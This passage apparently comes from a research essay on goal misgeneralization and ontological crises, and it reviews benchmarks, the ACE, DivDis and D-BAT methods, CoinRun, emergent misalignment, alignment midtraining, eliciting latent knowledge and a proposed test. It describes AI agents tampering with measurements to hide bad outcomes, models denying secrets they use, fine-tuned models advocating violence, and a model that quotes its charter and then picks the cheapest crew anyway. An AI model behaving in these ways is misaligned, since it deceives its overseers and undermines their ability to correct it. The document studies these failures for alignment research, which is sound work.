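Aligned AI set two targets. The first was the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate. The second was the average score over mix rates from 0 to 30%, expressed as an area under a curve and scaled so that a perfect algorithm gets 1. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* reported a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and an area of 0.903. Aligned AI achieved both records with its own method, which it had not yet published.

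These figures look less impressive when measured from the floor of 0.75: 0.925 covers 70% of the distance from there to 1, and 0.903 covers 61%. The photographs in which face and caption agree are easy, so most mistakes presumably involve the others. If all of them do, a score of 0.925 means that the classifiers are wrong about 15% of the conflicting photographs, which are the ones that matter. However, the area includes a mix rate of zero, where nothing in the data shows that face and caption can disagree, so no algorithm could be expected to do much better than 0.75.

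It is also easy to cheat on the benchmark by cropping the photographs so that one classifier sees only faces and the other only captions. Someone planning a competition around the benchmark asked how to prevent this, and was told to ask entrants not to do it, because cropping relies on the entrants' own knowledge of what the features are. Another reader agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark, but would prefer a commercial safety product to have such knowledge built in. The distinction matters for ontological crises because designers can build in knowledge only of the ambiguities they foresee.

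### How much depends on the data and the network

Before HappyFaces, Lee and colleagues had run a similar test of DivDis on modified versions of three standard datasets, from which they removed every labelled example that broke the correlation. In Waterbirds, for example, the remaining labelled photographs showed waterbirds only on water and land birds only on land. Older methods for dealing with spurious correlations can't be expected to work on such data, because they were designed for weaker correlations and don't use unlabelled examples. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced D-BAT, reports that earlier methods for adapting classifiers to new data also did no better than ordinary training when the correlation was complete. DivDis and D-BAT made progress on a problem that these earlier methods had not solved.

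Both methods turned out to be sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested them on images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. In the labelled images, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. D-BAT worked best when every unlabelled image broke this pattern, and DivDis when half of them did. At other proportions, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy.

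A simple case from the same study shows why. Points are scattered over a square, and only those in the upper-left and lower-right quarters are labelled. The rules "right half" and "lower half" fit these labels equally well. The designers want "right half", but ordinary training finds "lower half", so a method looks for a second rule that divides the square with a straight line. If all the unlabelled points lie in the other two quarters, the two rules disagree about every one of them, and D-BAT finds "right half" because it rewards disagreement everywhere. DivDis looks for a second rule that is independent of the first, so it draws a diagonal line that agrees with "lower half" on about half of these points. If the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly, "right half" is independent of "lower half" and DivDis finds it, whereas D-BAT turns the line too far, past vertical.

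The choice of network mattered almost as much as the mix rate. On two standard image datasets, using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best lowered scores by up to 20 points. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues could adjust those data so that one type of network found the intended rule while another did no better than guessing, or so that the result was reversed.

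Generating more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve results. This is discouraging for concept extrapolation, because one would hope that a list of ten would include the intended reading when a list of two does not. The experimenters assumed that someone would always pick the best candidate, so poor choices can't explain the result. A network's built-in preference for certain features may be too strong for a demand for variety to overcome. The experimenters studied DivDis and D-BAT, so ACE might behave differently.

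### ACE on six datasets

Daniels and colleagues wanted a method that depends less on one particular mix rate. In 2025, they compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets in which the labels fit two features perfectly:

| Dataset | What the labelled examples show | The two features |
|---|---|---|
| Toy grid | Points in two opposite quarters of a square | Horizontal and vertical position |
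| FashionMNIST–MNIST | Zeros with tops, ones with bottoms | Digit and clothing |
| CIFAR–MNIST | Zeros with cars, ones with trucks | Digit and vehicle |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water, land birds on land | Bird and background |
| CelebA | Blond women, dark-haired men | Hair colour and gender |
| MultiNLI | Contradictory sentence pairs with a negation word, other pairs without one | Contradiction and negation words |

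Each method trained two classifiers at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with three runs per setting. The score was again the average accuracy on both features, now reported as a gain over ordinary training. The two versions of ACE assumed that at least 10% (ACE 0.1) or at least 50% (ACE 0.5) of the unlabelled examples conflict.

At a mix rate of 10%, ACE 0.1 did best, but its performance fell as the mix rate rose. ACE 0.5 did best at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below 50%, where its assumption was false. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as in the 2023 study. D-BAT's typical score was low at every mix rate. It trains its classifiers one after the other, which works badly unless the first learns a single clean feature, and in some of these datasets neither feature is much simpler than the other.

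So neither version of ACE did best in every case. ACE 0.1's results declined even though its assumption was true at every mix rate in the experiment, and the true pair of concepts therefore always minimised the loss, as described in the previous section. A plausible reason for the decline is that ACE 0.1 trains on only the most promising 10% of the unlabelled examples, even when all of them conflict. In practice, designers need an assumption that is both true and close to the actual rate.

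Designers also have to choose between two forms of the loss. For the three simple datasets, in which both kinds of conflict are equally common, ACE used the form that requires disagreements in both directions. For the other three, it used the form that accepts disagreements of either kind. In CelebA, one of these three, about 98% of the conflicts are of one kind. Each form did better on the group it was used for, and the choice had a large effect. A designer who has no labels for the conflicting examples may not know which form to use.

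ACE has a practical advantage that these scores don't reflect. All such methods have settings to tune, and earlier researchers tuned theirs using labels for the new data, which designers are not supposed to have. ACE's loss on held-out data correlated almost perfectly with its eventual accuracy, so designers could use it to choose most settings without new labels. For DivDis and D-BAT, this worked well only at mix rates that suited them. The loss was less reliable for choosing the mix rate that ACE assumes. It gave a very strong signal on the artificial image datasets but only a moderate one on the photographs, and Daniels and colleagues already knew the true mix rates and test results when they chose their cut-off.

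On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis also learned the bird and the hair colour better than the background and the gender, although the labels supported both features in each dataset equally. Bird and hair colour were the intended features in the experiment, so a score for those alone would overstate DivDis's performance. Designers who wanted to classify backgrounds would have got a worse classifier from the same labels.

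### Incomplete correlations

Real data often contain a few labelled exceptions. To see how the methods cope with these, the same study used the original Waterbirds dataset, in which some labelled waterbirds appear on land and some land birds on water. The methods received only the bird labels. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with the spread between runs:

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
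|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. It is the most useful of the three for safety, because the average can be high even when the classifier usually gets one combination wrong.

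ACE 0.5 is clearly better than DivDis only at recognising backgrounds. Its leads on birds and on the worst group are within the spread of DivDis's results. Someone who needed only a bird classifier would have little reason to prefer ACE 0.5, but someone who didn't know which feature the designers meant would want both classifiers to be good. About half of the new photographs in this dataset conflict, and ACE 0.1, which assumes too low a mix rate, does 17 points worse than ACE 0.5 on the worst group, hardly better than ordinary training.

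D-BAT probably did poorly because, without separate labels for the background, its first classifier learned a mixture of bird and background, so a second classifier that disagreed with it had no clean feature to find. When the experimenters gave each method those labels, D-BAT's accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

The experimenters used labelled test data to match classifiers to features. The scores therefore show the performance a designer would get after picking the right classifier, and don't account for errors in picking it.

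### Detecting tampered measurements

The same study includes a task much closer to Armstrong's example of the agent that hacks its gas detectors. In this task, called measurement tampering detection, an AI agent acts and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. The measurements are always accurate in a trusted set of cases, but in an untrusted set the agent may have interfered with them to hide a bad outcome. A detector has to distinguish real successes from fake ones, although both produce favourable measurements. Fake successes made up roughly 10% of the untrusted cases.

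This is a complete spurious correlation. In the trusted cases, the outcome was good exactly when the measurements indicated that it was. Daniels and colleagues used two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, from a benchmark that Roger and colleagues had published in 2023. The detectors were built on small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

ACE needed no human answer to choose between its two candidates, because the experimenters' knowledge of how tampering works supplied the missing information about the goal. In this benchmark, agents never tamper when the outcome is truly good, so a conflict can only mean that the measurements look good and the outcome is bad. The experimenters therefore trained the classifiers to disagree only in that direction, and they knew they wanted the one that answered "bad" in these cases.

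They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The best method on both datasets was an existing one that looks for evidence of tampering, which scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that score on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE did worse than the tampering method but much better than two simpler baselines, one trained only on trusted cases and one that predicted the measurements. DivDis also beat these baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

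The winning method learns from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict one another, a sign that tampering has partly failed. ACE doesn't use the untrusted measurements at all, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it might be useful against an agent skilled enough to always avoid such contradictions. That would be an important advantage, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because the data included the failed attempts that the winning method learned from. A direct test would remove those attempts from the data before any detector used it.

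The size of ACE's deficit is also uncertain. The winning method scored only 0.95 and 0.86 in the original benchmark. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the models were initialised and the data ordered caused the discrepancy, and they warn against comparing their figures directly with the earlier ones. The unexplained gap of 0.10 on the stories is large enough to affect how one judges any method that was tested only once.

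### CoinRun: from classifiers to agents

A classifier that picks the wrong feature gives wrong labels, but an agent may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that term for a failure in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues an undesired goal. They point out that this can happen even when the designers' specification is correct, because the agent may learn a different goal that earns the same rewards in training.

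Langosco and colleagues provided a standard example in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple computer game. The player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters, which end the level if touched. Only the coin earns a reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles but kept running to the right, and collected the coin only if it was in their way.

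*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version of ACE to this problem. The team trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. For comparison, they used a policy that randomly alternates between three ways of moving right.

The ACE agent had the same kind of initial training. It then explored 50 of the new levels without reward, mostly by moving right, and recorded what it saw during the first 50 steps of each. From these recordings and its training data, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. A cautious version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the full version, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly, and chose the candidate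 with the correct goal. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

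Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. They are comparing the two agents' gains over the policy of moving right ($16.20 / 3.63 \approx 4.5$), but the ACE agent collected only about 21% more coins than the standard agent.

Subtracting a baseline is reasonable, because any agent that heads right will pick up some coins by accident, but the ratio depends heavily on the baseline chosen. If the simple policy had got the coin in 50% of levels, the same two agents would have shown a 2.4-fold improvement, and at 58% a twelve-fold one. The difference between the ACE agent and the standard one, 12.57 percentage points, doesn't depend on the baseline. With 50,000 test levels, luck in the choice of levels could account for well under one point of it. But the study doesn't report how much results varied across training runs, and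 that variation can be much larger.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the standard agent never practised in levels with a displaced coin, whereas the ACE agent both explored such levels and trained in them. The extra training was only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps, so it is unlikely to have made the agent much better at dodging monsters. Giving a standard agent the same extra practice, with a reward for moving right, would have shown how much of the gain came from familiarity with such levels.

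The agents' behaviour suggests that their goals differed. In one level, both jumped over the coin on their way to the right. The standard agent then stayed at the far wall, jumping up and down, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, monsters stood behind the coin, and the standard agent remained on the left while the ACE agent went straight for the coin. These are individual examples, but turning back makes sense only for an agent whose goal is the coin. The standard agent's 3.63-point gain, by contrast, could easily come from its skill at avoiding obstacles.

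The cautious agent did well because averaging the candidate goals is fairly harmless in this game, unlike in the choice between happiness and videos. Each goal gives a reward of at most 1, and the agent can often achieve both in the same level. It still got the coin less often than the agent that had a person's answer, by 6.28 points. It also could not have discovered the right goal by trying both and seeing which was rewarded, because the new levels gave no reward.

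The study's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates its results. The best agent missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, and the results don't distinguish levels in which it died from levels in which it pursued the wrong thing. They also lack a comparison with an agent trained with the true reward on displaced coins, which would show how high a score was possible. The study does show that one human answer, combined with unrewarded experience, can redirect an agent that has learned an ambiguous goal. Armstrong and colleagues believed that nobody had previously used methods of this kind in reinforcement learning.

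Other researchers could not easily check the result because ACE was proprietary in 2023. The 2025 study published its loss function but applied the method only to classifiers with two possible outputs, so it did not repeat the test on an agent.

### Wider tests and a new programme

CoinRun changes only the position of the coin. In May 2026, Brown and Young published a much larger study of how trained agents generalise, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They note that researchers lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in a new setting. They examine more than 100 training pipelines, in which agents learn one or more tasks in sequence, and observe the agents' behaviour in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Brown and Young do not test ACE, but testing it in their range of environments would be a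 good way to find out whether the CoinRun result depends on peculiarities of one game.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification* (2024) describes a method meant to make diversification practical for larger datasets. It finds difficult examples in the training set and encourages a group of classifiers to disagree about them, without comparing every pair of classifiers. It needs no examples from the new situation, which removes the sensitivity to unlabelled data that affected DivDis and D-BAT. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method improved accuracy on unfamiliar images and helped to detect them. But if face and caption agree in every training photograph, even the difficult ones contain no conflict between them, so the method seems better suited to incomplete correlations than to the problem in HappyFaces.

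Armstrong's plans have moved towards more general abilities. His 2026 post *Value generalisation 2* reports no new experiments on ACE. In it, he argues that people deal with new situations by noticing that something doesn't fit, selecting the concepts that matter, and weighing them against one another. He thinks large language models are good at the weighing but unreliable at the first two steps.

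Armstrong's illustration is an informal test of a recent model, Claude 5 Fable. The prompt describes a scientist who defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener then grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this small, pale, rather stupid individual isn't human. The model answered that the individual was human. Its answer even mentioned the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds with a plucked chicken, but it didn't raise the possibility that the "fellow" was a chicken. Armstrong concedes that the wording is misleading, but says that this is the point, since AI systems will encounter misleading descriptions. A single trick question is weak evidence, though, and one reader objected that a person at the scene would see the bird, while the model had only a few words of description. The example better illustrates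 how a missing interpretation can go unnoticed when every interpretation under discussion seems sensible.

In the comments, Armstrong adds that once researchers turn a problem into a benchmark, they can generally modify an AI to solve it without fixing the underlying weakness. He is talking about language models, but the point also applies to HappyFaces and CoinRun, where the researchers had already identified an ambiguity between two features and supplied unlabelled examples in which those features did not coincide.

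The CoinRun agent had also seen both coins and right-hand walls throughout its training, and it only had to learn which of them its reward was about. It never faced the problem of Dai's robot, whose new world model contains no coins. Success at CoinRun is therefore evidence that an algorithm can separate two familiar goals with very little human help, but it doesn't show whether any algorithm can carry a goal over to new basic entities.

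## Testing whether values survive a change of world model

Unlike Dai's coin-collecting robot, a language model has no utility function that somebody wrote for it. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text, from which it learns human concepts. They then train it on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers and written principles. Its values are whatever dispositions this training leaves behind, and nobody can extract them as a list of numbers. Researchers can instead observe how the model behaves in cases its training did not cover, and several groups did so in 2026.

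### How trained values extend to new cases

A narrow change in training can broadly alter a model's behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on incorrect advice, and even on data that looks harmless.

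Most of these studies measured the effect with a few dozen questions or fewer, and used another language model to judge the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe a larger test. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 altered models, and tested these on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out items on the subject of a model's own training, because a model that has learned to write insecure code shows nothing new when it writes malware. If $r$ is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

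$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5, because it is half the largest possible rise. A model's average shift across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly shifted, so the content of the answers must have caused the change.

These averages hide large differences between models. When two altered models had the same score on the eight questions that most earlier studies used, they typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour. The models that had learned insecure code scored zero on those eight questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. The most extreme results are also uncertain. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on tests of capability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes, and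 the fine-tuning method may have affected only part of Qwen3.8-27B's network. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that effect disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length.

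The same thing can be studied with good values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to others. They took 66 values from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models, and had enough data to compare training on 49 of them across four base models and two training methods. They tested the models on 11,188 dilemmas in which two values conflict. If a model upheld a value in 60% of the relevant dilemmas and training on a different value raised this to 80%, the effect was 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to 100%.

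They then tried to predict these effects before training. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted the measured effect, with a rank correlation of 0.05. A developer who reads a list of principles therefore learns very little about how training on one will affect the rest. Predictions were better when they used the difference between the network's internal states when its answers uphold a value and when they violate it. The best predictions from internal states reached 0.45, against a ceiling of 0.89 for any method that treats the influence between two values as equal in both directions. The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in different models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is mildly encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, although the models learned from similar text about the same world, which could also explain the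 agreement.

### Two motives behind the same choices

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to concept extrapolation. In midtraining, developers train a model on documents about how it should behave, after the initial training on text and before the later training on examples. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives each run to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year and has rules for ties. Another set describes dispatchers who maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew.

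After midtraining, the models learned from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. This is a complete spurious correlation, like the one between smiles and captions in HappyFaces, but here the midtraining documents could influence which motive a model learned. In new cases where the motives conflict, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

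The experimenters then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

Another version tested whether documents can teach rules that no later example demonstrates. All the examples now favoured the charter, but they involved only five of its seven clauses. A model that had read the documents complied with the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had not. In a smaller model, compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing any dispatcher applying them. This matters for ontological crises because nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour towards entities that have not yet been discovered.

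Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. However, the results agree with earlier ones in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Midtraining on documents about misbehaving AIs worsened behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

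None of these studies replaces a model's ontology. The dispatcher chooses among crews, runs and prices in both training and testing. The dilemmas and questions in the other studies concern people, lies and weapons, which the models already knew about. Baines and colleagues came closest to introducing a new entity in a second experiment, on an invented programming language called Python 4 that has a third truth value, "Perhaps". But the model first reads an account of the language, and it keeps its old concepts of program and value. The studies measure how far training spreads, which motive a model follows where training leaves a gap, and how easily a few examples overturn what it learned. An agent in an ontological crisis would face those problems too, but only after it had worked out what its old goal refers to in the new ontology.

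### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

One could object that language models have made this last step easy. They have learned messy human concepts from text far more successfully than many researchers expected, and can discuss whether an uploaded mind is a person or whether a replica of a diamond is a diamond. If physicists adopted a new theory, a good enough model could presumably explain how they would redescribe happiness in its terms. A designer could then tell an agent to pursue what people mean by "happiness" and leave the translation to the agent.

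*Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post on an AI alignment forum, accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows. It describes two AIs that both seem to make people happy during training, by telling jokes, buying flowers and listening to people's troubles. The first pursues a concept of happiness that matches the human one only while the AI is weak. Once it becomes powerful, it puts each person in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second has several drives, such as for energy and memory, but never had one for happiness. The balance of those drives happened to produce kind behaviour in training, but it produces different behaviour when the AI's abilities grow.

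Either AI could fully understand what people mean by "happiness". The post points out that even GPT-4 could explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count. But that knowledge could be separate from whatever drives the AI's actions. The post compares the second AI to primates, which did not misinterpret the concept of genetic fitness when they invented condoms, because they had never been pursuing it.

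Some readers doubted that the two failures are distinct. One argued that both AIs acquired the wrong goal and that a single clean concept differs from a jumble of drives only in degree. Another would call the first case a badly specified objective, since the AI still does well on the objective its trainers set. The distinction is worth keeping for ontological crises because the first AI has a concept that one could try to extend correctly. Extrapolating "happiness" better would not help with the second AI, because its behaviour doesn't depend on that concept.

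Baines and colleagues found that a model could describe its charter accurately without reliably following it. The model that had seen 2% of conflicting examples gave an accurate description of the charter and, in conversation, endorsed it about as often as the model that had not. The two differed only in their choices of crew. In a related experiment, a model that reasons in writing before it answers often used the charter's rules to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

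The optimistic argument still has some force. It was once an open question whether any set of examples could convey a concept such as "good" to a machine. If a model acquires the concept while developers can still shape its goals, they only have to connect those goals to it. People who remain worried expect the model's understanding to become good enough only when the system is already too capable to correct, or to be accurate for ordinary cases but not for the extreme ones that a powerful optimiser seeks out. For example, a network that recognises faces in photographs may give its highest score to an image that nobody would call a face. In either case, interviewing an agent about its goal tests only its knowledge, so testing the goal itself requires observing what the agent does when different interpretations of the goal conflict.

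### Eliciting latent knowledge

Finding out what an agent knows is also hard if its answers can't be trusted. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train a system to report what it believes about the world, in terms people understand, even where people can't check the report.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates latent knowledge with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it remained a latent variable for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from where they had calculated. An AI may be in Galle's position relative to its users because it has better instruments or because it draws better conclusions from the same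 data.

The central difficulty is that two different systems can give the same answers in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training (2026)* describes them in Christiano's terms. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available. If the judge is right about every training question, both systems get a perfect score. Their answers differ only on questions the judge would get wrong, and those are the questions people most need help with.

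Friedl and colleagues make this precise. They call an answer honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable. They prove that a training method may produce the simulator if the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation, and if the method doesn't favour any of the agents that are fully capable in training over the others. If the judge's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent is a simulator. Despite the paper's title, this doesn't prove that the problem is insoluble, because the result covers only training methods that depend solely on an agent's behaviour. It doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal states.

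Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested such a method on questions with known answers. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition questions, for instance, a model with "Bob" in its prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They built 96 of these models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

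They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as its input, to tell true statements from false ones in Alice contexts, and applied it in Bob contexts. They measured its success as the share it recovered of the gap between a probe that reproduces Bob's mistakes and a probe trained on correct answers:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

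The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. It recovered 75% when the probe was trained only on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob ones. The average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing, so 75% corresponds to a score of about 0.79. The models evidently still represented the correct answers in some form while giving wrong ones.

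In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave models secrets that they used in their replies but denied knowing. One model replied as if its user were a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The most effective techniques supplied the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, which often revealed what it would not say when asked directly.

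These experiments and the work on measurement tampering come closest to testing ontological crises with known answers. They separate what a system represents from what it outputs, and the experimenters can score the result. But the hidden facts are sums and a user's gender, for which the model and the experimenters have the same concepts. Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They set aside what they call ontology mismatch, and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model. An agent that has replaced "person" with three new kinds of thing would be in that position if its owner asked whether everyone was safe. A human simulator would answer yes whenever the owner would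 think so, while a direct translator would first have to explain that "everyone" had become ambiguous.

### What a valid test needs

A test of whether a goal survives a change of ontology must meet four requirements. First, the experimenters must fix the goal, and all the agent's evidence about it, before the agent receives its new model. If they adjust either afterwards, they may unintentionally fit the goal to the new model's entities.

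A valid test must also change the entities in the agent's model of the world. Moving the coin in CoinRun or putting the wrong caption on a face only rearranges things the agent already knows. The new model must predict the world better than the old one and have no variable that corresponds to the old concept. De Blanc's corridor meets this requirement only weakly, since it replaces four cells with five of the same sort.

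The data used to teach the new model must not contain hints about the goal. This requirement is strict, because in the dispatcher experiment 164 examples among thousands were enough to reverse a model's motive. A hint could be a label such as "pseudo-person", or a reward that happened to be higher when one kind of thing was present. A language model may also have picked up hints in its original training. Baines and colleagues invented a world partly to avoid this, but they acknowledge that avoiding it completely is difficult.

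Finally, the test needs a standard of correctness. The other requirements make this one harder to meet, because in cases like carbon-14 they leave the agent without the information to work out the answer. Scoring only the final choice would then reward luck, so the test must also record whether the agent recognised which parts of the answer were undetermined.

### Three standards of correctness

The most exact standard is a rule that the designers write down and hide from the agent. The dispatcher's charter is one example. It picks exactly one crew whenever any crew qualifies, so a program can score thousands of decisions without a human judge. A hidden rule tests whether the agent found out what its designers meant, but not whether what they meant was sensible. It also marks a reasonable reading as an error if the designers chose a different one. For instance, they could write a rule that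 counts the perfect replica of a diamond as a diamond, or one that doesn't.

A panel of people could judge how reasonable a translation is. The panel would look at the old goal and the new entities and say which of them the goal should now cover. This would catch absurd results, such as valuing electricity in place of warmth, that a badly written rule might endorse. But panellists may disagree, and combining their views can produce a reading that none of them holds. Suppose that "person" has split into three kinds, A, B and C, and that each of three panellists counts two of them:

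| Panellist | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | counts | counts | does not |
| Second | counts | does not | counts |
| Third | does not | counts | counts |
| Majority | counts | counts | counts |

Each of the three kinds wins a majority, although every panellist would leave one out. An agent scored against the majority would lose marks for agreeing completely with any single panellist. The panel can also judge only what its members understand, so a system trained on its verdicts might, like the human simulator, learn to satisfy the panel instead of extending the goal well.

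A third standard is how people settled a past case, such as the redefinition of death or the ownership of airspace above private land. These changes were real, and the people involved had values at stake. Experimenters could give an agent the old concept and the new facts, then compare its proposal with what happened. However, modern text already includes the answer that landowners can't forbid overflights, so a fair test would need a language model trained only on text written before aeroplanes made this a question. Each case also has only one outcome, which people may have reached by compromise, by accident or because one side had more power. A different outcome might have been just as faithful to the old values. For example, physicists could have gone on using "mass" for relativistic mass.

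A hidden-rule test measures whether an agent recovered an intention, a panel measures whether other people accept the result, and a past case measures whether the agent would have followed the path people took. An agent could do well on one test and badly on the others, so experimenters who use only one should at least say what it measures.

### A test in which "person" splits into three kinds

The following design is my own proposal, not a report of an experiment. It uses a hidden rule because that gives the clearest scores.

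A program simulates a small settlement in winter. The agent's old model contains people, rooms and stoves, and the agent's goal is to keep as many people warm as it can with a limited supply of fuel. It then receives a new model that predicts the settlement much better. The new model consists of tiny cells that exchange signals, and none of its variables is called "person" or corresponds to one. The people in the old model are patterns of cells in the new one. These patterns come in three kinds, A, B and C, which behaved identically in all the old records. The kinds differ only in something with no moral associations, such as the route signals take around the pattern.

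Each kind either counts as a person or doesn't, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ readings of the goal, including one in which none of the kinds counts. That reading is included because a goal can turn out to refer to nothing, like an instruction to find a sister who doesn't exist. Before the test, the experimenters choose the intended reading at random and hide it. An agent that guesses will be right one time in eight. The agent may also point to an individual pattern and ask whether it counts as a person. Three yes-or-no answers, one for each kind, are enough to identify the intended reading.

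The random choice is important. If the experimenters decided that all three kinds count in, say, half of the trials, an agent that always assumed this would succeed in those trials without noticing that anything had changed.

The first score measures whether the agent notices the ambiguity before it starts to distribute fuel. An agent that raised an alarm after every update would get a perfect score, so the experiment also needs control settlements, in which all the former persons turn out to be of a single kind that counts. The score is then the percentage of split settlements in which the agent reports an ambiguity, minus the percentage of controls in which it does. An agent that reports one in 90% of the split settlements and 80% of the controls scores 10 points.

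The second score is whether the agent's list of readings contains the intended one, and the third is how many answers it needs. Both depend on how well the agent has divided up the new model:

| How the agent groups the patterns | Readings on its list | Chance that the list contains the intended reading | Answers it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 2 | 25% | 1 |
| Two groups, with two kinds merged | 4 | 50% | 2 |
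| Three groups, as intended | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| Five groups, with needless subdivisions | 32 | 100% | 5 |

An agent that merges B and C, for example, can produce only the four of the eight readings in which both count or neither does, so the intended reading is missing half the time. The agent will ask two questions, receive two truthful answers and be confident in a goal that may be wrong. The agents that understand least ask the fewest questions, so the number of answers shouldn't be the main score. The agent in the last row makes the opposite mistake. It finds the right reading but wastes its owner's time, as Soares feared.

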